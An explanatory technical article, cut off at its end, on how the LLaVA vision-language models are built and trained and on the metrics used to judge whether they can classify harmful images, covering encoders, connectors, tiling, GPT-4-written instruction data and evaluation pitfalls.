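# LLaVA's visual instruction tuning: how it works, what a chat-tuned language model contributes, and whether it yields judgements of harmful content

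## The parts of a vision-language assistant and how its judgements are scored

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a family of open AI models that answer written questions about images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the first version by joining two existing networks, an image analyser and a text chatbot, and training them together on questions and answers about everyday photographs. None of that training data was labelled for violence, hate or other harmful content. Online platforms need software that can recognise such content, and a model that can discuss any picture may be suitable. How well it recognises harmful content depends on what each part learned beforehand and what the joint training added.

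### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token in a text. To write something new, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

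A model with only this training is a base model, which completes text and does not follow instructions (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). If a user types "Is this picture suitable for children?", the model could plausibly continue with a second question, as if both came from a questionnaire. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user wants.

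To remedy this, they first trained OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by contractors. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the next-token objective and changes only the training text. The contractors then ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the base model with 175 billion.

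Another of their observations is more relevant to LLaVA. The tuned models could answer questions about computer code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the tuning data. GPT-3 could also do these tasks, but it needed careful prompting. So tuning can make an ability the model already has easier to use.

LLaVA's original backbone, Vicuna, went through the imitation step only. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on a public website. The training computed its loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so Vicuna learned to produce the answers and not the questions. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. On 80 text questions, with GPT-4 marking each answer out of ten, Vicuna scored 694 points in total against 513 for plain LLaMA.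 The team called this evaluation "non-scientific", and it measured the quality of chat, not knowledge. The team also warned that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety. Any ability Vicuna has to recognise harmful content therefore comes from LLaMA's training text and ChatGPT's answers in the shared conversations.

### CLIP and the three parts of LLaVA

LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe two networks trained together, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. Each batch had 32,768 pairs,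 so matching an image to its own text among that many candidates requires the image vector to contain whatever distinguishes one caption from another.

This is enough to classify images without a language model that generates text. To sort photographs by animal, one embeds the sentences "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat." and chooses the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. In this way CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, and matched an earlier network trained on the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. It did poorly on more specialised or abstract tasks, such as counting objects. Some later LLaVA models use SigLIP instead of CLIP. SigLIP works similarly but treats every image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question, according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

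LLaVA has three parts: CLIP's image network as the vision encoder, Vicuna as the backbone, and a small connector that converts image features into vectors the backbone can process like word embeddings. Liu and colleagues chose Vicuna because it followed instructions best among the openly available models of the time. Training has two stages. The alignment stage trains only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. Visual instruction tuning then trains both the connector and the backbone, using 158,000 instructions and answers that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from descriptions of the images. The vision encoder stays frozen in both stages. The backbone still learns by predicting the next token of an answer, but the image now comes before the text.

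### Where an ability could come from

When LLaVA correctly identifies a threat in a picture, that success could come from the vision encoder, the backbone's earlier training on text, or visual instruction tuning. The encoder stays fixed during training, so the rest of the model cannot recover a detail missing from its features. The backbone may have learned from text what a swastika stands for without having any link between that knowledge and an image. Visual instruction tuning can supply the link, but it can also overwrite some of what the backbone had learned.

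Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, tried to separate these sources. They trained their own language models on different mixtures of text, attached vision encoders, and trained the combined models in two stages much like LLaVA's. The more code, mathematics and science the text contained, up to about three quarters of the mixture, the better the finished models did on visual questions that need reasoning. The improvement was nearly the same with three different vision encoders, which suggests that the text caused it. On perception tasks, by contrast, scores for recognising things varied with the encoder, and scores for reading text and charts fell most when the researchers removed perception examples from the visual instruction data.

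By analogy, LLaVA's ability to spot a knife should come mainly from its encoder and visual training, and its ability to understand a cruel joke mainly from text. This is only an expectation, because most of Han and colleagues' backbones had 3 billion parameters, none had been chat-tuned before being trained on images, and their tests did not cover harmful content. Vicuna's text training also had two stages, LLaMA's original training and then fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations. Separating their effects requires comparing a LLaVA model built on LLaMA with one built on Vicuna.

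### Four steps in a judgement of harm

Take a photograph of a bleeding arm, posted with a line of text. A judgement about it involves four steps:

1. Seeing what is there: an arm, blood, a bandage, the words.
2. Grasping what it means: a first-aid lesson, or a boast about self-injury.
3. Applying a safety policy, which might ban graphic wounds but exempt medical teaching.
4. Committing to a label, "safe" or "unsafe".

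A failure at any of them can produce a wrong label. Even a correct label doesn't show that the model applied the policy, since a model that calls every picture of blood unsafe will often be right.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, tested parts of this chain separately. They broke the published policies of large platforms into 93 small rules and wrote tasks around 2,166 combinations of image and text. LLaVAGuard-7B, which was tuned specifically to judge unsafe images, scored highest of the ten models tested at deciding whether a rule about visible content applied, with an F1 score (defined below) of 83.7 out of 100. It scored 35.9 on rules about purpose, such as an exemption for raising awareness, and zero on recognising that one rule overrides another.

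That last task used only the policy's text and no image, so poor image processing cannot explain the failure. We also can't conclude that safety training destroyed the skill, because Lu and colleagues compared LLaVAGuard with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size that scored 38.2 on overrides, and the two models may differ in many other ways.

A model can score respectably on the same benchmark and still apply a policy inconsistently. Lu and colleagues completed each unclear case in several ways, varying the audience or the purpose of the post. The general model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.1 when they marked each answer separately, but it got all versions of a case right only 35.4% of the time. That was the best result of any model, compared with 84.2% for human experts.

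The fourth step can fail because a language model predicts the label as it does any other text. Even when its internal features contain usable evidence of harm, the model may write "safe" because that word is more likely overall, or it may write a cautious paragraph with no label.

### Scoring the labels

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them unsafe, and that a classifier calls nearly everything safe:

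| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "unsafe" | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Classifier answers "safe" | 95 | 899 | 994 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures, which Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, analyses in detail, give very different pictures of it:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all images | 904 ÷ 1,000 = 90.4% |
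| Precision | unsafe images flagged ÷ all images flagged | 5 ÷ 6 = 83.3% |
| Recall | unsafe images flagged ÷ all unsafe images | 5 ÷ 100 = 5.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracy on unsafe and on safe images | (5.0% + 99.9%) ÷ 2 = 52.4% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 9.4% |

Accuracy and precision look good, but the classifier misses 95 of the 100 images it is meant to find. Its balanced accuracy is barely above the 50% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Its F1 is low because F1 stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. Many papers report macro F1, which is usually the average of the classes' F1 scores, but Opitz points out that a second formula has the same name and can give a quite different number.

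The social network Bluesky's own moderation system fails in this way. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and found 2.7% of them unsafe. The system had a precision of 100% on these posts and a recall of 12%, for an F1 of 22%. With only about 27 unsafe posts in the sample, a single post changes recall by almost four percentage points, but recall would still be low after any plausible correction.

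The same sample also showed the opposite failure. Shieldstral, a model tuned for safety classification, caught 96% of the unsafe posts but flagged a third of all posts, with a precision of 7%. Google's general model Gemini 3.5 caught 67% with a precision of 55%. Their F1 scores are 13% and 60%, but their balanced accuracies, calculated from the same figures, are almost equal, at roughly 82% and 83%. Balanced accuracy gives the safe posts as a group the same weight as the unsafe ones, so hundreds of false alarms among nearly a thousand safe posts lowered Shieldstral's score only slightly more than missing nine unsafe posts lowered Gemini's.

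The share of unsafe items in a test set also affects precision, but not balanced accuracy. A classifier that catches 80% of unsafe images and clears 90% of safe ones has a balanced accuracy of 85% on any test set. Its precision is 89% if half the images are unsafe, but 18% at Bluesky's share of 2.7%. Many research benchmarks contain far more harmful material than an ordinary feed does, so precision or F1 measured on them will not hold in use.

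Unlike these measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the classifier's threshold, the score above which it labels an item unsafe. AUROC needs a score for each item, such as the probability that a model gives to the word "unsafe". It equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one, as described in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025). A random ordering gets 0.5 whatever the share of unsafe items, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, and a perfect ordering gets 1. If a model gives every unsafe image a score of 0.4 and every safe one 0.1, its scores separate the two groups perfectly and its AUROC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, it labels every image safe, so its recall is zero.

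The way an answer is extracted from CLIP can greatly affect its score. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on Hateful Memes, a dataset in which the hate often lies in the combination of picture and words. Comparing each meme with written descriptions of the two classes gave an AUROC of 0.633. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features from labelled memes reached 0.773. Both methods used the same encoder, so its features contained information about hatefulness that the comparison with text missed.

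## How an image is turned into input for the language model

A linear classifier reduces CLIP's features to one score, such as how likely a meme is to be hateful. LLaVA instead passes the features to a language model as several hundred vectors, alongside the words of the question. For the earlier photograph of a bleeding arm, the question could be "Is this picture safe?"

### From pixels to patch features

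*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which takes square images 336 pixels wide. If the photograph is wider than it is tall, the software shrinks it and adds blank bars to make it square. With a 16:9 picture, the bars fill more than 40% of the square. Cropping would avoid the bars but might cut off the arm. *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with a third, squeezing the whole picture into a square. Cropping was clearly worse. With CLIP, squeezing did slightly better than adding bars, but the difference was not statistically significant.

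CLIP's image network then divides the 336 × 336 pixel square into 24 × 24 = 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. It takes in each patch as 588 colour values (three per pixel) and turns it into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The network's layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of red skin also reflects the bandage next to it. The first LLaVA used a 224-pixel version of the same network, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches.

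LLaVA takes these vectors from just before CLIP's last layer. In the original LLaVA paper, Liu and colleagues tested features from before and after that layer on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, some with pictures. Accuracy was 90.92% with features from before the last layer and 89.96% with features from after it. They guessed that the last layer's features focus on global, abstract properties of an image, while those from the layer before keep more local detail. This fits CLIP's training, which compares a single vector for the whole image with a text.

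The evidence for this choice is thin, though. The gap is about 41 of the 4,241 test questions, and ScienceQA only partly depends on vision. A text-only GPT-4 got 82.69% right.

### The connector

The word vectors in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna have 4,096 numbers, so the connector must turn each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096. The first LLaVA did this with a single matrix:

H = W · Z

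Here Z contains CLIP's patch features, one column per patch, and W is the matrix that training adjusts. Each column of H is one visual token. For this backbone, W has 4,096 × 1,024 = 4,194,304 weights.

LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has two matrices with a fixed nonlinear function σ between them:

H = W₂ · σ(W₁ · Z)

Without σ, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and the second layer would add nothing. The connector now has about 21 million weights:

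| Part | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| W₂ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Bias terms | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Total | | 20,979,712 |

That is still only 0.3% of the whole model. The connector also applies the same weights to each patch separately, so it can't compare patches or count objects, and the encoder or the backbone has to do that.

Adding the second layer helped a little. Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 one change at a time, and this one raised accuracy on GQA, a test of questions about objects and their relations, from 46.8% to 47.3%. It also raised the score on MM-Vet, which grades open-ended answers out of 100, from 26.3 to 27.8. Later, increasing the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels added 1.1 points on GQA but lowered the MM-Vet score by half a point. The largest gain on GQA came from adding GQA's own training data, and the largest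 on MM-Vet came from moving to a 13-billion-parameter language model.

Other systems of the time had far more elaborate connectors. InstructBLIP used a separate small transformer to condense the image into fewer tokens, and its developers trained it on 129 million image-text pairs. With Vicuna language models of the same size, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% and InstructBLIP 34.5% on VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. This shows that a simple connector can give good results, but not that it is better than a complex one, because the two systems also differ in resolution and instruction data.

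The software places the 576 visual tokens in the same sequence as the tokens of the question, and the backbone processes them all together. In a short exchange about the bleeding arm, the visual tokens make up nearly all of the input. They only have to be vectors from which the backbone can predict the right answer, and need not match the vectors of any words.

### The alignment stage

A new connector starts with random weights, so its output is initially noise. The alignment stage trains the connector before the backbone's weights change. Liu and colleagues filtered CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, down to 595,000 pairs and rewrote each pair as a one-turn conversation. The user provides the image and asks for a brief description, and the assistant replies with the original caption. Training raises the probability of the caption's tokens while the encoder and the backbone stay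 frozen. Only the connector's weights, W, can change, so they must learn to produce vectors that lead Vicuna to write the right caption. One pass through the data, in batches of 128, takes about 4,650 updates.

Although the alignment stage teaches only short captions, the resulting model can sometimes answer questions about an image. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 after this stage alone by showing it a picture of a man and asking the colour of his shirt. The model answered in a full sentence. When they added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." Vicuna could evidently still follow a formatting instruction when its input included visual tokens, though this is one example and not a measured rate.

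Researchers disagree about whether the alignment stage is necessary. When Liu and colleagues skipped it in the first LLaVA and trained directly on ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 90.92% to 85.81%. They concluded that alignment helps preserve the knowledge in the pretrained parts. But when Karamcheti and colleagues rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 and trained the connector and language model together from the start, the single-stage model did slightly better across twelve benchmarks than the two-stage one (p = 0.00558) and took 20–25% less compute to train.

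The two tests differ most in how much the connector could learn without the alignment stage. In the ScienceQA experiment, it trained on 12,726 questions, repeated twelve times, and some had no picture. In the Prismatic experiment, it trained on 665,000 varied examples, most of them with images. When there are few examples, the backbone's weights change while the connector is still producing poor vectors, and much of the training goes into improving the connector, which captions could have done. A larger set gives the connector enough training to learn to produce useful vectors. The experiments also used different connectors and resolutions, and the ScienceQA result comes from a single benchmark on which the model had been trained. Still, the amount of data is the most plausible explanation for the different results. A direct test would repeat the comparison with the same model and instruction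 sets of several sizes.

*What Else Influences Visual Instruction Tuning Beyond Data?* (2024), a blog post by LLaVA's developers, also suggests that the alignment stage has limited influence once the instruction set is large. The developers varied the captions used for alignment, then tuned each model on the same 790,000 instructions. The average over eight benchmarks was 67.4 with the usual 558,000 captions and 66.4 with CC12M, a public set of about 12 million. It was 69.3 with a filtered set of 12 million web images, so quality made some difference.

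The developers gained more by training the whole model on better captions. They had an earlier LLaVA model write detailed descriptions of 3 million images. The average score was 67.7 when they trained only the connector on these descriptions, and 70.7 when they trained the full model on them in an extra stage after ordinary alignment. A connector with 21 million weights can learn to translate features but has little capacity to store new knowledge about what pictures show.

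### Training the encoder

The first LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 keep the vision encoder frozen throughout training. Karamcheti and colleagues found that training the encoder along with everything else made results significantly worse (p = 0.00381), especially on tasks where the model must locate an object in the image. They suggested that the dataset may have been too small or too uniform, or that training the model to generate text may not help the encoder retain fine spatial detail.

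From LLaVA-NeXT (2024) onwards, LLaVA models also train the image encoder. LLaVA's developers found that the encoder's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, should be five to ten times smaller than the language model's to keep training stable. *LLaVA-OneVision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a rate five times smaller.

Some evidence suggests that an encoder can improve in this way. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a model whose encoder, RICE-ViT, was trained together with the backbone on 85 million captioned images and then on millions of instructions. Its developers then built two new LLaVA-style models, one with the encoder from a finished model and one with the original RICE-ViT. The model with the trained encoder averaged 64.8 on tests of reading text and documents, against 61.1 with the original, and 73.4 against 70.8 on general visual tests.

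This doesn't contradict the Prismatic result, because OneVision-1.5 was trained on over a hundred times more data and wasn't tested on the localisation tasks where the Prismatic models' scores fell most. Training may therefore let the later models pick up details that the original encoder missed, such as a small weapon.

### Tiles and an overview

The largest version of CLIP that OpenAI released accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. Shrinking a photograph to that size can make small print unreadable, and the meaning of many memes depends on their text. Adapting CLIP to larger images usually requires more training on many image-text pairs. Liu and colleagues avoided this training in LLaVA-1.5-HD, an experimental version that cuts a large image into tiles and encodes each tile separately.

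That model uses the 224-pixel encoder. The software splits an image of 448 × 448 pixels into four tiles of 16 × 16 patches each, then reassembles them into a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 visual tokens. It removes tokens that cover only blank bars and adds a marker at the end of each row, because the grid's shape now varies from image to image.

Because the tiles are encoded separately, when the edge of a tile runs through the bandaged arm, the features of each half contain no information about the other. LLaVA-1.5-HD therefore also encodes a reduced overview of the whole picture at 224 pixels, which adds 256 tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the overview raised the GQA score from 62.9 to 63.8 and the MM-Vet score from 31.9 to 35.1. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, the score rose from 1,425.8 to 1,497.5.

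The tiled version scored 57.5% on VizWiz, compared with 53.6% for the ordinary 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and 62.5% compared with 61.3% on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in photographs. Its MME score was slightly lower. Liu and colleagues also reported that the model invented far fewer details at 448 pixels. They attributed this to training answers that mention details too small for the encoder to resolve at lower resolution, which teach the model to mention things without visual evidence. On POPE, a standard test of whether a model claims to see absent objects, the gain was at most half a point, so the benefit may lie mainly in long descriptions.

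LLaVA-NeXT made tiling standard. For a grid of a × b tiles, with T tokens per tile, the number of visual tokens is

L = (a × b + 1) × T

where the extra 1 is the overview. Four tiles of 336 pixels give (4 + 1) × 576 = 2,880 tokens. LLaVA's developers measured the effect in a small model with a SigLIP encoder, which produces 729 tokens for a 384-pixel view. They trained it with up to four tiles and then restricted the views it received at test time:

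| Views at test time | Maximum visual tokens | DocVQA (documents) | ChartQA (charts) | POPE (absent objects) | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single view | 729 | 37.3 | 29.0 | 80.8 | 60.3 |
| One tile and overview | 1,458 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Up to four tiles and overview | 3,645 | 58.8 | 49.2 | 85.4 | 59.6 |

Tiling strongly affects the document and chart scores but has no effect on ScienceQA. Some of the loss in the first row, however, arises because the model was always trained on an overview with tiles, so a single view was an unfamiliar kind of input. Adding one tile to the overview raises the document score by 7.6 points, even though the tile is nearly the same picture and adds hardly any detail. A model trained on single views would probably lose less.

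Using more tiles takes more computation. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of visual tokens and increases the computation for attention, the step in which every token interacts with every other, sixteenfold. LLaVA-OneVision allows grids of up to 6 × 6 tiles, which would produce 37 × 729 = 26,973 tokens. Li and colleagues capped the total at 7,290 and shrank each view's grid of features to fit, leaving about 197 tokens per view. Images split into fewer tiles keep more tokens per view. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026), for example, LLaVA-OneVision's encoder produced the full 729 vectors for each of four views.

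The token cap matters because the detail available to the backbone depends on the number of tokens as well as pixels. When LLaVA's developers raised the maximum from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6 tiles but kept the cap at 3,645 tokens, the DocVQA score fell from 58.8 to 56.7. With a cap of 7,290 tokens, it rose to 62.7. Enlarging small images to fill more tiles roughly doubled the training time and brought no overall improvement, since it adds no detail.

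The two newest LLaVA versions have dropped tiling. Their encoders accept images at native resolution, so the patch grid grows with the image and every patch can exchange information with distant parts of the image. To limit the number of tokens, *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, and the MLP, which learns during training what to keep, turns them into one visual token. Plain pooling, which merges neighbouring features before the MLP, also cuts the number of tokens to about a quarter, but it lowered the DocVQA score from 58.8 to 46.9 in the developers' earlier experiments with the small SigLIP model.

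### The versions of LLaVA

The overall design has stayed the same since 2023, but every part has changed at least once, the language model most of all. LLaVA-NeXT began with models that included Vicuna and Yi-34B. *Stronger LLMs Supercharge Multimodal Capabilities in the Wild* (2024) then used the newer Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5 families. The latest release is *LLaVA-OneVision-2*, whose paper is dated 2 December 2026.

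| Version | Vision encoder | Connector | Backbone | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | CLIP | One linear layer | Vicuna | 224 pixels, 256 tokens |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP | Two-layer MLP | Vicuna 1.5 | 336 pixels, 576 tokens |
| LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | CLIP | Two-layer MLP | Vicuna 1.5, Yi-34B, later Llama 3 and Qwen-1.5 | Up to 4 tiles of 336 pixels and an overview, 2,880 tokens |
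| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | SigLIP | Two-layer MLP | Qwen2 | Up to 36 tiles of 384 pixels and an overview, at most 7,290 tokens |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) | RICE-ViT | Two-layer MLP on groups of four patches | Qwen3 | Native |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 (2026) | OneVision-Encoder | Two-layer MLP, after merging groups of four patches | Qwen3-8B | Native, 196 tokens for a 392-pixel frame |

The token count in the last row is calculated as before. A frame 392 pixels wide has 28 × 28 = 784 patches, and merging each group of four into one leaves 196 tokens.

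Most of what is new in LLaVA-OneVision-2 concerns video. Video files store many frames as changes from neighbouring frames, and the software uses these changes to assign its visual tokens to the parts of a clip where something happens. The model is also much better at spatial reasoning than its predecessor, OneVision-1.5, averaging 63.5 against 51.1 over eleven benchmarks. It has not improved on general image and document tasks. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* reports an average of 79.7 over eleven benchmarks for these tasks, against 80.0 for OneVision-1.5. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, the new model scores 78.2 against 82.6. The older model may therefore be the better choice for a meme with small lettering.

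## The instruction data and what it teaches

After the alignment stage, the connector produces visual tokens from which the backbone can write a short caption. Visual instruction tuning then trains LLaVA to give full answers to the questions people ask about pictures, such as how many objects a picture contains, what is happening in it or why it is funny. Hardly any such training data existed in 2023, so Liu and colleagues used the text-only GPT-4 to write it for the original model.

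### Writing about pictures from text

The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. For each one, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 five captions and a list of the objects in the picture, with the coordinates of a box around each object. GPT-4 wrote three kinds of example, which together form LLaVA-Instruct-158K:

| Kind | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 58,000 | Several questions and answers about objects, numbers, actions and positions |
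| Detailed description | 23,000 | A long description, in reply to one of 16 standard requests |
| Complex reasoning | 77,000 | A question that requires inference, with a step-by-step answer |

The researchers wrote only a few examples of each kind for GPT-4 to imitate. For the conversations, they told it to answer as if it were looking at the photograph and to ask only questions it could answer with confidence.

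One of the photographs shows a black SUV in an underground car park. A caption reads "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." The object list contains three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars. Four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of each object's box as fractions of the picture's width or height. One person's box is [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694], so this person stands between 68% and 77% of the way across the picture.

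GPT-4 used this text to write a conversation about the type of vehicle, where it is parked and what the people are doing. It also wrote a three-paragraph description and a question about the challenges the people face. The answer to that question mentions the passengers' comfort and the driver's view, neither of which appears in the captions.

GPT-4's description contains two probable mistakes. It mentions two backpacks and two suitcases, but one backpack's box, [0.755, 0.413, 0.846, 0.692], is almost identical to one suitcase's box, [0.758, 0.413, 0.845, 0.690], so the annotators probably labelled a single bag twice. It also places the other suitcase near the centre of the parking area, although that suitcase's box lies between 10% and 17% of the way across the picture, close to the left edge. A writer who could see the photograph would probably have avoided both mistakes.

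Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *To See is to Believe*, found similar errors elsewhere in the data, especially about colour and location. They had GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, write new examples while looking at COCO photographs. Then they trained LLaVA-1.5 with 110,000 of the new conversations in place of LLaVA-Instruct-158K and left the rest of its training data unchanged:

| Test | 7B, original data | 7B, new data | 13B, original data | 13B, new data |
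|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 63.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| MME (yes or no) | 1,510.7 | 1,472.9 | 1,531.3 | 1,572.0 |
| POPE (yes or no) | 85.9 | 84.0 | 85.9 | 85.3 |

The clearest gains are in the first two rows, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. Results on questions with a fixed answer are mixed, and the POPE score fell at both sizes. So better descriptions improved conversation but didn't reliably improve recognition, perhaps because LLaVA-1.5 learns recognition mainly from other parts of its data.

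### The training sequence and the loss

The training software joins each example into one sequence. For the conversation about the car park, the sequence starts with a fixed system message taken from Vicuna. The visual tokens and the first question come next, in random order, followed by the answer and a marker that ends it. The later questions and answers follow, and the image is not repeated.

Given an image and instructions, the probability of the answers is

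p(answers | image, instructions) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the product runs only over tokens that belong to the assistant's answers, and x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ are all the text tokens before xᵢ, including the questions. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which one can write with a mask mᵢ over the whole sequence:

Loss = − Σᵢ mᵢ · ln p(xᵢ | image, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

| Part of the sequence | mᵢ | Effect on the loss |
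|---|---|---|
| System message | 0 | Context only |
| Visual tokens | 0 | Context only |
| Questions | 0 | Context only |
| Answers | 1 | Training raises their probability |
| End marker after each answer | 1 | The model learns when to stop |

Suppose an answer consists of the tokens "black" and "SUV" and an end marker, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = −ln 0.36 ≈ 1.02. The loss doesn't include the probabilities of the question's words, but the question and the image still affect it because the model's predictions depend on them. The connector learns from this loss because changing a visual token changes the probability of the answer.

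The loss measures only how well the model predicts GPT-4's text, not whether that text matches the picture. In the car park example, training therefore makes the model more likely to mention the second backpack, whether or not it exists. The original model went through the 158,000 examples three times in batches of 32, or about 14,800 updates, which took under ten hours on eight A100 processors.

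### Which kinds of data matter

Liu and colleagues trained versions of the model on different parts of the data and tested them on 90 new questions. They took 30 COCO photographs from outside the training set and had GPT-4 write one question of each kind for each photograph. The text-only GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer from the captions and boxes. It then acted as judge, marking both the reference and LLaVA's answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The scores below are LLaVA's marks as a percentage of the reference's:

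| Training data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| No visual instruction tuning | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

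The model in the last row had a chat-tuned backbone, Vicuna, yet its score is close to the minimum, which is about 10 because the lowest mark is 1. Learning to chat about text was therefore not enough to give good answers about images. But this result doesn't show whether chat tuning helped, because Liu and colleagues did not run the same test with plain LLaMA as the backbone.

Some of the 64-point improvement probably comes from the form of the answers. The connector had learned only from short captions, which get low marks from a judge that rewards detail. Adding about 9,000 descriptions and reasoning examples to the conversations raised the overall score by 6.7 points, while adding the remaining 91,000 raised it by only 4.6. This supports the explanation, because a few thousand examples can show a model how long and thorough its answers should be but can't teach it much about the visual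 world.

The model trained without conversations also did better on the conversation questions than the one trained only on conversations, scoring 81.5 against 76.5. Liu and colleagues concluded that reasoning data improves conversation too. That may be right, but the first model had more training examples, 100,000 compared with 58,000. The judge may also have given higher scores to the longer answers that descriptions and reasoning examples encourage.

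### What the GPT-4 judge can miss

The judge worked from captions and boxes, so it could not check anything they left out. If LLaVA correctly mentioned a knife that no caption or box included, the judge might have treated it as invented. It could also have accepted an invented detail that suited the scene.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked GPT-4, used as a text-only model, to settle disagreements between its own answers and LLaVA's on ScienceQA. One question was whether a rocking chair was made of wood or silk. LLaVA answered silk, and GPT-4 chose wood because silk is an implausible material for a chair. GPT-4 was right, but it had used only general knowledge. This approach works for ordinary pictures but fails when the picture is unusual, as a harmful one often is.

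The scores also favour LLaVA because GPT-4 wrote the training answers, the test questions and the reference answers, and then marked the results. A model that has learned to write like GPT-4 on COCO photographs has an advantage that it would lose elsewhere. Liu and colleagues built a second test, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), from 24 varied images, including memes and paintings, with detailed descriptions written by people. LLaVA scored 67.3 overall, with 81.7 on reasoning and 52.5 on description. The overall score may have fallen from 85.1 because LLaVA lost its advantage, because the researchers chose the second set to be difficult, or for both reasons.

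When the judge marked the same set of answers three times, the overall score varied by only 0.3 points. The marks are therefore repeatable, but this check would not reveal a bias present in all three rounds. The comparison between training sets is more trustworthy than the 85.1 itself, because the same judge marked every version. Even in that comparison, differences of two or three points mean little with only 90 questions.

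### The habit of answering "yes"

The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. In one example, researchers gave it a photograph of a refrigerator containing strawberries and plain yogurt, and it answered "yes" when asked whether there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt. They suggested that it sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", detecting the parts but not how they relate.

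In the LLaVA-1.5 paper, Liu and colleagues attributed the habit to a lack of suitable yes-or-no questions in the training data. Such a gap is likely because GPT-4 wrote the data from captions and boxes, which list what a picture contains. That makes it easy to write questions about objects that are present, but riskier to write them about absent ones, since an object missing from the list may still be in the picture.

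Bayes' rule shows how an unbalanced training set affects answers:

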